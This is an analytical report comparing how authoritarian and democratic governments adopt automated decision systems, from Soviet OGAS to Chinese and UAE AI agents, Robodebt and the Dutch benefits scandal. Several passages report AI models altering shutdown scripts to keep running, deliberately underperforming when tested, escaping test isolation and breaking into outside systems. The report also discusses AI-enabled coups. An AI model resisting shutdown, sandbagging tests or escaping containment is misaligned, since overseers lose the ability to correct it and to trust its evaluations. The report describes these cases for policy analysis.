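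The rule protects judges' jobs, but it also suits the Party. Chinese judges are responsible for their rulings for life, so the Party always has someone to punish for a bad one. Some courts have also used software that warns a judge's superiors when a draft ruling differs from those in similar cases. A judge with a heavy caseload may prefer to follow the software, because he would have to explain his ruling only if he departed from it. Police officers in Xinjiang had a similar reason to accept the platform's flags.

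The rules usually describe AI as assisting people, but public tenders are an exception. The Opinions propose agents for the "end-to-end management" of bidding, and the bidding guidelines of February 2026 had already envisaged AI leading and humans assisting. One explanation is that the central government sees local officials' discretion as the problem in tenders, while in court it needs a person to answer for the verdict. The difference may also arise because comparing bids is much easier than judging a criminal case.

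### Loss of control in official documents

TC260 has published three versions of its safety framework, one each September since 2024. In the first, the committee wrote that it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The second version added that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, and it made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. According to Sheehan and Singer, it also recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

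TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, treats the danger of losing control of AI as partly present already. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, and that people should watch whether this will exceed human foresight and control. A box describes models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they recognized a test, and models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems. The committee concludes that such behaviour calls into question whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests are valid.

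The last point also applies to China's political tests, since a model that recognizes a test could give approved answers to the regulator and different ones to the public. None of the examples in the box involves political content, but the method of testing is the same.

The third framework is no more binding than the Opinions. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says it is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by state radio (央广网), an official from a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration admits that routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors and weak guardrails still has gaps.

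### What Chinese leaders have said

Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also quotes him as saying that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that wants countries to halt the race to build superhuman AI, treats such statements as evidence that China would cooperate. Such statements are at least consistent over time. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned at an earlier conference that AI could escape control by improving itself.

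China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarizes an article published in September by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen wrote that hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumours, and that this directly threatened China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also warned of foreign spies who use AI to collect data, and of Chinese citizens who give secrets to foreign chatbots. The Straits Times adds that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to critical infrastructure. In these accounts, AI is mainly a weapon for China's enemies. Chen called for a national platform to monitor AI risks and for faster legislation. His ministry would probably gain influence from such a platform, but the cyberattacks he described are a real danger.

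Xi's phrase can cover both the loss of human control over AI and the loss of Party control over it. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". For most governments these are separate problems, since an AI system can obey its human owners while they defy the state. Chinese leaders rarely distinguish the two in public. A kill switch would address the first problem, and rules on political content address the second.

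### Does China deploy first and govern later?

Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way". Framework 3.0 supports this description, because its first priority is to promote AI innovation and development. It also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision, with some tolerance for mistakes. In the state radio report, a researcher at an official institute describes the approach as governance that runs alongside the technology.

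Chinese leaders have also rejected American proposals to slow down AI development. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowdown, including in China. The analyst Lian Jye Su said that Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). Eric Xu of the technology company Huawei even thought Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "feel the risks" that Americans were discussing (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026).

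According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts have a more substantial reason for their confidence. They think warnings of disaster assume agents with unlimited resources and permissions, whereas humans can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and shut it down. These limits are sensible for a purchasing agent but less reassuring for a system that can get around them, as the models in TC260's own examples did. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

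Official priorities have shifted slowly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that loss of control was possible but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Low probability alone does not justify low priority if the damage would be very large. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception and loss of control to its safety tests. But when an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the American company Hugging Face that July, a state-directed outlet covered the incident in neutral, technical language and proposed no new policy. ChinaTalk's *china on the hugging face incident* infers that such threats may not yet be a top priority for decision-makers.

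The contrary view is that China regulates AI before companies release it. Thorbecke calls its AI regulations burdensome and thinks American politicians can no longer use China as an excuse for doing nothing. Chinese companies must register public chatbots and test them before release, and the Opinions would let regulators decide which uses of agents are acceptable in sensitive sectors before companies deploy them there.

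Both descriptions are accurate, but for different risks. Since 2023, the government has checked political content before release. It has published warnings and recommendations about agents that exceed their instructions, while ministries promote the use of agents. One reason may be that the Party has decades of experience with dangerous speech and almost none with software that exceeds its instructions. Speech is also easier to test, since an official can read an answer and decide whether it is acceptable, while an agent may work properly for months before it does something harmful. The difference could narrow if regulators turn the agent recommendations into binding standards, as they did with labelling.

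A government that deploys first needs to learn of failures quickly. According to the ChatGPT essay that Cowhig reproduces, the state would probably learn of a dangerous AI failure even if the public did not, because organizations must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, sometimes within one to four hours, and face punishment for hiding them. But the first report has to come from the company or office where the agent failed. A city official who has promised his superiors rapid adoption has a reason to describe the failure as an ordinary software fault, and if the agent's reasoning is opaque, his superiors will find it hard to prove him wrong.

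## The United Arab Emirates: half of government on AI agents

On 23 April 2026, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that half of federal sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", but it did not list the decisions agents would make. China's ministries, by contrast, sorted agents' decisions into kinds without setting how many an agent should make.

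The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. The ruler of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is its president, and the ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, is vice-president and prime minister. The country has no political parties, and the federal assembly can advise the cabinet but cannot stop it. The target covers only the federal government. Each emirate also has its own administration, and Abu Dhabi and Dubai have their own AI projects.

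### Who runs the programme

According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the president gave the directive and the prime minister announced it. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the president's brother and head of the Presidential Court, oversees the programme. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. In May the cabinet told every ministry and federal agency to form a team under its own minister or head.

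The prime minister said the government would assess ministers and directors general partly by how fast they adopted the technology. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, called the plan reckless in the Taipei Times and dismissed speed of adoption as "a vendor's metric". They left out another criterion, "quality of implementation", which the prime minister mentioned in his post on X, quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*.

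Their objection still has force because, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, the team that sets a ministry's targets and indicators works under the minister whose performance depends on them. Suppose a ministry offers 40 services, and four account for 90 percent of applications. If the minister moves 20 of the little-used services to AI agents, the ministry reaches 50 percent, but agents handle only about 6 percent of applications.

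In June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each promised to move 75 percent of their work to AI agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. Al Gergawi and Sheikh Mansour, the two men in charge of the programme, head these bodies. The Presidential Court would have less to fear from what its agents found than the powerful Chinese officials whom the Zero Trust trial avoided, because it runs its own AI platform.

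### What the agents decide

Official descriptions of the agents became more modest after the first announcement. In April the prime minister wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", though he also described it as a partner "to support decisions". The strategy the cabinet approved in November refers to models "supported by Agentic AI". The programme's Arabic name, as given in Al Bayan's report of the November meeting, means "assistant AI".

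The government launched its first four agents in May. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes nearly all their work as helping staff. Under this report's definitions, the procurement, tax and customer service agents count as decision support. The fourth manages IT services, so it may make some technical decisions by itself.

Agents elsewhere in the country go further. Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) reports that AutoGov, a feature of Abu Dhabi's public services app, TAMM, handles paperwork and pays what a user owes without being asked. Renewing a vehicle registration this way delegates a task more than a judgement, because an official has little to decide, but issuing a building permit takes more judgement. Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, reports that Dubai Municipality said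 in August it was building an agent to issue permits for villas by checking drawings against the building code.

| System | Its work | Who decides | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | Speeds up sourcing | Procurement staff | Launched in May |
| Tax audit agent | Checks data and assists reviews | Apparently the auditors | Launched in May |
| Customer service agent | Finds information for staff | Service staff | Launched in May |
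| Technical support agent | Manages IT services and assists technicians | Partly the agent | Launched in May |
| AutoGov (Abu Dhabi) | Renews documents and pays fees | The agent, in routine cases | In use |
| Villa permits (Dubai) | Checks drawings and issues permits | The agent, as planned | Under development in August |
| Cabinet adviser | Advises the cabinet | The cabinet | Unveiled in September |
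| Mira | Takes requests and completes transactions | Not specified | Due in March 2027 |

AI has only an advisory role at the top of government. The prime minister unveiled the cabinet's AI adviser in September, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026). A month earlier, more than 100 officials had met to extend the programme from services to policy, foresight and the structure of government. They already had a slogan, "human leads, AI enables", but Al Jundi's *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making* reports that they were still discussing how to identify and classify the tasks that agents would take on.

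### Who could override them

The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), a page on the official portal, promises that agents will carry out "authorised actions" and that people will get human support "when needed". It does not explain who decides when support is needed. The government has a detailed guide for its agencies, but only in Arabic. The Week (2026), an Indian magazine, writes that officials will keep judgement over "consequential matters", without naming a source or saying which matters qualify.

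Outside experts at a roundtable organized by the think tank ORF Middle East have been more specific. They wanted humans to remain central to decisions on immigration, welfare, health care and security screening. They also wanted people to be able to reach a human official, appeal, and have a decision reversed. The government's public statements do not commit it to these recommendations.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who loses his residency because an AI agent cannot read his employer's filings. Two policies that the cabinet approved in April could make such a mistake harder to correct. One makes digital records the official source of core data, and the other has agencies collect data once and share it. A wrong entry about the worker could then spread between agencies and remain until someone with the authority to change it did so. In Abu Dhabi's app, an agency cannot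 close a complaint about a broken streetlight until the person who reported it confirms the repair. The federal plans for residency mention no comparable safeguard.

The two critics also cite failures abroad, all involving simpler systems than AI agents. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which a royal commission condemned, wrongly pursued 433,000 welfare recipients. In Arkansas, a court stopped the use of an algorithm that had cut home care for disabled people. In the UAE, the rulers appoint the judges, and newspapers rarely criticize the government. The leadership would therefore learn of many failures from the ministries, which it assesses on speed.

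The rulers will have strong formal power to override the agents. FedAI, the shared platform on which federal agencies are to build and run agents, has a single gateway for access, so the cabinet could in principle cut off every agent that uses it. Doing so would disrupt ministries' work once they had reorganized around the agents. If agents did half of a ministry's work and its staff had shrunk by a quarter, the remaining staff could do only about three-quarters of the work by hand.

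### What was running by late 2026

Almost all the evidence comes from the government, the state news agency WAM, or outlets that repeat them. They do not report how many federal decisions agents make alone, how often agents make errors, or how often officials override them.

Some tools were in use before the programme began. FAHR's *UAE Government Launches HR AI Agent* (2025) announced a personnel agent for more than 50,000 federal employees eight months before the government launched what it called the nation's first cohort. The state oil company ADNOC was also ahead of the ministries. In May its head said the company had more than 115 agents in functions such as finance and auditing, and that employees were using 3,000 models they had built for their own jobs.

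In June the government gave 50 federal entities 90 days to design and begin implementing one agent-based service each. Noqta put the deadline in mid-September. Earlier that month, according to Middle East AI News, the council overseeing the programme reviewed the first phase, which had mostly consisted of surveying services and training staff, and cleared the projects ministries had submitted for launch. In November the council again reviewed progress on AI, but Emarat Al Youm's report, taken from WAM, does not give the number of services running.

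The cabinet approved the strategy and FedAI only on 25 November, seven months into the two-year period. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that Mira, an agent through which people will request federal services, will be available from March 2027. The strategy also aims to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90 percent. This may mean cutting errors by 90 percent, for example from 20 percent of outputs to 2 percent, since raising an accuracy rate of 80 percent by 90 percent would give 152 percent. The cabinet would need to know the present error rate to measure such a cut.

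In late 2026 the programme was still largely a plan. The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026) therefore lists it as a hazard, meaning something that could cause harm, rather than an incident. The programme could still succeed despite its slow start, because ministries could add agents quickly once the platform works.

### Why the rulers might fear delegation less

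The federal bureaucracy is small. The government plans to train 80,000 employees, while Soviet planning alone occupied some 3 million officials in 1960. More than 400 ministers, senior officials and media executives attended the retreat in May, so one event reached a large share of the people who could obstruct the programme. A small bureaucracy helps with the rollout but does not guarantee cooperation. Mayang county in Hunan switched off Zero Trust even though its administration is much smaller.

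The rulers also have few rivals. Axios attributes the speed of change to an "all-powerful royal family that controls government and business". No party apparatus can turn against the programme as East Germany's did against Ulbricht's reforms. The other emirates' rulers are the nearest equivalent, but the 50 percent target does not cover their administrations, so it does not show whether they would let federal AI agents take over their work. The lack of visible opposition is also weak evidence that there is none. The resistance in Hunan became known because a Hong Kong newspaper interviewed the people involved, and Emirati officials have little reason to speak so freely.

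Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population. They cannot vote and usually need a job or an investment to stay, so wronging them carries little political risk. If this were the main reason for the rulers' confidence, the government would probably have tried agents on foreigners first, but the first list of services covers citizens as well as residents and businesses. Foreigners with money or rare skills can also leave, which gives the rulers a reason to treat them well, although a construction worker has much less leverage.

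The government's role as an employer may even limit how much it delegates to agents. Many Emirati citizens work for the state, and secure government jobs are part of what the rulers offer them. Replacing thousands of clerks with an agent would hurt the people whose loyalty matters most to the rulers. This may be why the government has promised to train every federal employee, and why Al Gergawi insists that agents do not replace people.

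The rulers' ownership of the programme is the best-supported explanation. The Soviet finance minister could propose an alternative to Glushkov's network, but an Emirati minister who did the same would be opposing the president. The agents would also take over decisions now left to clerks and middle managers, while the cabinet would keep its own discretion. But the rulers' ownership also makes it harder for officials to report that the agents are failing, because they would be criticising the president's project.

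The rulers may also be calm because they have delegated so little. A procurement assistant does not threaten anyone's authority, and the announcement immediately brought prestige and attention from investors. Their confidence will be tested more if an agent refuses a permit to a well-connected family or auditors cannot explain a large tax bill.

### Foreign models and chips

On 27 November the government named 17 companies as partners in FedAI, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, according to Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*. The UAE has developed its own language models, such as Falcon, but it relies on American designs for the most advanced chips and needs US government permission to import them. In July Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration was expanding access to these chips as a reward for the UAE's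 help in the war with Iran.

The rulers can dismiss a minister who disobeys, but they have no such hold over a foreign supplier or the government that regulates it. The strategy's answer is to keep at least 90 percent of agents within secure government infrastructure. This protects data and makes it harder for outsiders to interfere, but the effect on dependence varies with the technology:

- If Washington stopped chip exports, installed chips would keep working, and the shortage would grow over months or years.
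- If a supplier withdrew a model that ran on its own servers, the agents using it could stop the same day.
- If the government held its own copy of the model, the agents could continue, but without the supplier's updates.

The last arrangement offers the most independence, but Emirati engineers might still be unable to tell whether the model has a hidden flaw. The 90 percent target concerns where the agents run, so a ministry could meet it without anyone in the country understanding how its model reaches an answer.

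### Kazakhstan's AI director

Kazakhstan, another oil producer with a dominant executive, gave an AI system a more formal role. In October 2025 its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which controls the national railway and many other large companies, announced that an AI system named SKAI would join its board with a full vote. The fund said it had trained SKAI on its internal documents and past board decisions, using a Kazakh language model and a domestic supercomputer. By that account, Kazakhstan depended less on foreign models than the UAE does.

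SKAI's single vote would seldom decide anything, because with eight human directors on the board, it would settle a question only if they split four to four. That would happen 27 percent of the time if each director voted at random, but only about once in 200 votes if each independently supported management's proposal nine times in ten. The vote's legal force was also doubtful, because Kazakh company law reserved board seats for natural persons. The government owns the fund and could remove SKAI whenever it liked.

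SKAI's analysis could have more influence than its vote, since a director who disagreed with it might have to explain why. An Emirati permit agent would have no board seat but could decide thousands of applications without anyone else reviewing them. Board minutes that recorded SKAI's votes beside those of the human directors would be needed to establish whether it has ever decided anything.

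## What the cases share and where they differ

Centralized regimes have both embraced and resisted computerized decisions, sometimes in the same country and the same decade. The table below compares the main cases. It leaves out Kazakhstan's AI director and the Chinese army's decision aids, because little about their use is public.

| Case | Whose decisions it would displace | Who could check the output | Who could override it | Outside pressure | Outcome |
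|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal planning (USSR) | Planners and price-setters | A few mathematicians | Gosplan | Economic race with the West | Rejected, except for narrow tasks |
| OGAS (USSR) | Ministries | The network's operators | Politburo | American computing | Refused in 1970 |
| VRYAN (USSR) | Nobody's, formally | KGB | Politburo | Nuclear rivalry | Adopted as advice |
| Perimeter (USSR) | The leaders', after their deaths | Duty officers, barely | Duty officers | Nuclear rivalry | Adopted with a human crew |
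| East German cybernetics | Party officials and planners | Managers and specialists | Party leadership | Competition with West Germany | Adopted as doctrine, then repudiated |
| Cybersyn (Chile) | Nobody's, formally | Managers and staff in Santiago | Managers and officials | Strikes and American hostility | Partly built, ended by a coup |
| One-child projections (China) | Couples | A few specialists | Party leadership | Weak | Used to support the policy |
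| Xinjiang platform | Residents and junior officers | Regional authorities | Officers in theory, their superiors in practice | Weak | Adopted |
| Zero Trust (China) | Local officials | Party inspectors, with difficulty | Inspectors and local governments | Weak | Switched off in several places |
| Health codes (China) | Travellers and guards | Local officials | Local officials | Pandemic | Adopted |
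| AI agents (China) | Clerks and other junior staff | Varies by office | The user, in principle | AI race with the United States | Encouraged, within limits |
| AI agents (UAE) | Clerks and middle managers | Ministries and suppliers | Cabinet | Competition for investment | Adopted as policy, mostly unbuilt |

The clearest difference between the systems that regimes kept and those they dropped is whose decisions each would have taken over. Regimes had the power to override both kinds. The Politburo could have cancelled OGAS at any time, just as the UAE's cabinet can cut off its agents. The ability to check the output doesn't distinguish them either, since few people could do that in any of these cases.

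### Whose discretion the systems reduced

This suggests the hypothesis that regimes adopt systems that reduce the discretion of subordinates and citizens, but resist systems that reduce the discretion of anyone who holds a veto. A veto here means the practical ability to stop a system or keep it from working, with or without a legal right. Soviet ministries had such a veto because the Politburo needed them to run the economy, even though they could not formally overrule it.

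The hypothesis would be circular if the only evidence that somebody had a veto were that they had blocked a system. One can avoid this by asking beforehand who would have to supply the data or keep the equipment running. Soviet ministries controlled the factory figures that OGAS needed, and local governments in Hunan could turn off Zero Trust themselves. People in Xinjiang had no such control over the platform, because cameras, checkpoints and visiting officials collected their data whether or not they cooperated.

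Comparisons within one country are the best evidence, because the political system and available technology are roughly the same. Soviet industry installed controls for furnaces and chemical lines much faster than management systems that could expose what managers were hiding. In China, the authorities kept the Xinjiang platform, which relied largely on crude rules, while several local governments dropped the more sophisticated Zero Trust. East Germany's party likewise repudiated a theory that threatened officials' work but went on buying computers.

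Perimeter is harder to explain. Soviet leaders could easily accept a system that would take over their decision only once they were dead. But the fully automatic version would have removed only the discretion of a few duty officers, who were subordinates without a veto, so the hypothesis predicts that the high command would have welcomed it. Instead, the commanders apparently rejected it for fear of starting a war by accident.

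Chinese judges are another exception. They cannot veto the Party, but the Supreme People's Court has ruled out replacing them with machines, which leaves the Party with a person to punish for a bad verdict. Rulers sometimes leave a decision with a subordinate because they want someone to catch the machine's mistakes or take the blame for them.

The 1980 population projections fit the hypothesis only superficially. They supported a policy that took decisions away from couples and gave officials more power to enforce it. But most of the dates suggest that the leaders had already chosen the policy. If so, they used the projections as an argument for it and did not delegate the decision, so the case is little evidence of which computer systems a regime will accept.

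Judged by who supplies the data, ministers in the UAE should have a veto, because each ministry sets its own targets and runs its own team. They have so far accepted the programme, perhaps because they cannot refuse the president or because agents have not yet touched anything they value. If the hypothesis is right, ministers will hand over routine renewals long before they let agents award contracts or make appointments. A list of the services each ministry has handed to agents would show whether they are following this order.

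### Rival explanations

Cost and immature technology explain many delays. Soviet mainframes broke down constantly, Cyberstride's warnings came too late, and the UAE was slow to approve its shared platform. But regimes did not consistently keep the systems that worked and drop the ones that didn't. Several governments that used Zero Trust dropped it even though it caught thousands of officials. The Soviet state refused to connect its computers, then spent heavily on unconnected ones. Technical weakness may therefore affect how fast a system spreads more than whether powerful people will tolerate it.

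Ideology mattered most in the case of Kantorovich's prices, which conflicted with the labour theory of value. Yet doctrine does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Even after it softened and Kantorovich won the Lenin Prize in 1965, planners did not let a calculation set prices. In East Germany, Hager's fullest attack on cybernetics came after the party had abandoned the reform. In both countries, doctrine gave opponents respectable arguments, but they might have found others without it.

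A change of leader explains the timing of several reversals. Honecker's rise ended official enthusiasm for cybernetics, and Pinochet's coup ended Cybersyn. Song Jian found an audience only after Mao's death. But Soviet policy on a national network changed little when Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev, and Zero Trust ran into trouble under Xi even though it served his campaign against corruption. A new leader seems to matter most when he depends on different people than his predecessor did, because that changes who holds a veto.

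Foreign competition has a more mixed record. Nuclear rivalry led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. ARPANET revived interest in OGAS, but the project still failed. The Xinjiang platform spread without any foreign rival to match. Competition can get leaders to consider a system, but people who would lose from the system may still oppose it.

The strongest rival explanation is that opacity matters less than who owns the system. No regime in the table clearly rejected a system because its leaders could not follow its reasoning. The Politburo received monthly scores from VRYAN, which hardly anyone outside the KGB could check. Officials in Henan even benefited from opacity when they turned protesters' health codes red. China's political tests for chatbots are a partial exception. They respond to opacity, but the state imposes them on company-owned systems.

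The ownership and discretion hypotheses usually lead to the same prediction, because the owner of a system rarely uses it against himself. They lead to different predictions for the UAE, which depends on American chips and has taken on foreign partners. If ownership were decisive, the rulers should have been more reluctant to rely on technology they do not control. They went ahead, perhaps because a foreign supplier does not compete with them for power at home. The discretion hypothesis explains this case better, though the rulers could change their minds if a supplier cut off its models.

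### Robodebt

None of these explanations requires a dictatorship. Australia is a democracy with independent courts, but between July 2015 and November 2019 its government used an automated system called Robodebt to demand money from welfare recipients who did not owe it.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains the method, which was simple. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. In an invented example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. The system treats her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, it calculates that she owes A$250 for each fortnight on benefits,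 or A$3,250 in total.

Anyone could have followed this arithmetic. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement of a class action over the scheme, wrote that its flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials. The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Recipients had to find old payslips and bank statements to prove that they owed nothing. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme found that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

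The first checks failed to stop Robodebt. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt*, the Ombudsman recommended improvements in April 2017, and a Senate committee recommended putting the scheme on hold that June. In the same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions, ruled against income averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the department neither appealed nor changed its method. An appeal would have made the rulings public, so by accepting defeat in individual cases the department kept the system running for everyone else.

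Officials also deceived the people who were supposed to check them. In its *Monthly update March 2026* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) concluded that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), one had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 and the other had misled officials preparing a cabinet submission in 2015. Evidently, ministers in a democracy can also receive false reports from their officials, even when those officials don't fear prison for telling the truth.

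Two test cases in the Federal Court stopped Robodebt. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in February 2019, as did Deanna Amato in a separate case. Both were clients of Victoria Legal Aid. In November, after receiving legal advice about the challenges, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. On 25 November it conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful. The class action and a royal commission followed.

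In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That total seems to include all the cancelled debts, about A$1 billion of which the government never collected. Refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion, nearly twice what the scheme wrongly took.

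The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended opening the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts and giving a public body the power to audit them. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney) argues that reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

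In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. It used risk scores to choose whom to examine, and DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that dual nationality counted as a risk factor. According to AP, an innocent administrative error could trigger a fraud investigation. DutchNews.nl's *Over 1,100 children of childcare benefit victims taken into care* (2021) reports that the authorities took over 1,100 of the affected parents' children into care between 2015 and 2020, though the figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the scandal.

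The software was only part of the problem. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, blames laws that treated mistakes as fraud and imposed very large repayments. Agencies also had to justify spending on fraud control by the money it recovered, which encouraged them to look for fraud where there was none. A more accurate risk score would have sent fewer innocent families into this process but would not have made the penalties fairer.

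Dutch courts were slower to help than Australian ones. The country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld the strict repayment rules for years. It began to consider whether a repayment was proportionate only in 2019 (Verfassungsblog, 2021). By then the scandal had been public for about a year, and the Ombudsman had reported on the benefits cases in 2017. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials and published its findings in 2020, and Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021.

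The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) found serious failings in every branch of government but concluded that the rule of law had eventually worked. The 2024 inquiry was less reassuring, finding that members of parliament and journalists had themselves pushed for harsh treatment of fraud and that the underlying patterns persisted. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that compensation also went to at least 20,000 people who were not real victims. They received €30,000 or more each, a total of at least €600 million.

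### Does regime type matter?

Both democratic governments adopted systems that burdened people with little influence, as the hypothesis would predict for a centralized regime. Australian welfare recipients had no practical veto in 2016 but eventually gained one through a court case. Dutch parents gained one only after press attention, parliamentary pressure and a change of view among judges. People whom the Xinjiang platform flagged had none of these options. Regime type may therefore have less effect on which systems a government introduces than on who can later gain a veto, and how soon.

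*From Democracies to Autocracies* compared six surveillance, policing and military systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found that the features that enable authoritarian practices "do not map neatly to regime type", although the researchers had expected them to vary significantly between types of regime. One such feature was weak human review. Israeli analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each person marked as a target in Gaza by Lavender, a military system with an error rate of about 10 percent. American police often gave vague reasons for searching a network of licence-plate cameras, which made audits ineffective. Another feature was the use of civilian data by police. Moscow introduced Sfera so that metro passengers could pay with their faces, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

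The study supports the claim that democracies can build dangerous systems. It is weaker evidence that regime type makes no difference to what happens after they are built, because the researchers looked for features that enable abuse and left those that might prevent it for later work. Some of their findings suggest a difference. Outside evaluators had tested only two of the six systems, both in democracies, the British police's facial-recognition vans and an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud. The Amsterdam program was also the only one officials had formally dismantled, after audits found bias and it did worse than the method it was meant to replace. But democratic government does not guarantee correction, since the British vans and the American cameras were still spreading.

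### Limits of the evidence

Twelve cases are too few to separate six explanations, especially when several apply to the same case. The hypothesis about discretion also came from these cases, so its fit with them is a weak test. A better test would use other systems, such as tax or customs software in Vietnam or Saudi Arabia.

Most of the cases are also famous, usually because they were ambitious, harmful or strange. Historians would not have written about a payroll program that a ministry adopted without argument, or a proposal that never got past a deputy minister. The democratic cases have the same problem. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are well known because somebody exposed them, so they cannot show how often democracies fail to notice such errors.

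Differences in the sources could make it look as if centralized regimes used to resist computers and now embrace them. The quarrels inside the Soviet and East German governments are known from archives and retired officials. For China, outsiders depend on leaks, official documents and a few interviews, and nearly everything known about the UAE programme comes from the government. Press releases report successes and leave out internal disputes, so officials in Beijing and Abu Dhabi may be having arguments like the one over OGAS that outsiders won't read about for decades.

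Official claims of adoption are poor evidence that a government has delegated decisions. The Soviet count of management systems did not show how many did little except bookkeeping, and the UAE could reach its 50 percent target by counting agents that do similarly routine work. To judge the UAE's claim, outsiders would need figures that the government has not published, and would have to know whether agents have taken over any decisions that ministers used to make.

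## What this implies for power concentration and loss of control

Soviet ministries could obstruct OGAS because the Politburo needed them to run the economy. Advanced AI could take this leverage away from officials by both doing their work and reporting on it. Officials would find it much harder to stop a ruler who no longer needed them, but he would depend on the AI and on anyone else who could control it.

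### How advanced AI differs from earlier systems

Most earlier systems produced information for people to act on. Even in Xinjiang, where software chose whom to investigate, an officer had to visit the house. AI agents already do some office work by themselves, and a more capable AI that controlled drones and robots could replace police officers and soldiers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, covers systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

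A government can also copy a trained model as many times as its computers allow, which changes the risk of betrayal. If one official in a hundred would betray the ruler, a ruler with 1,000 officials can expect about ten traitors, and the other 990 can probably contain them. If he instead runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw, most likely no copy has the flaw, but there is a 1 percent chance that they all have it and fail at the same time.

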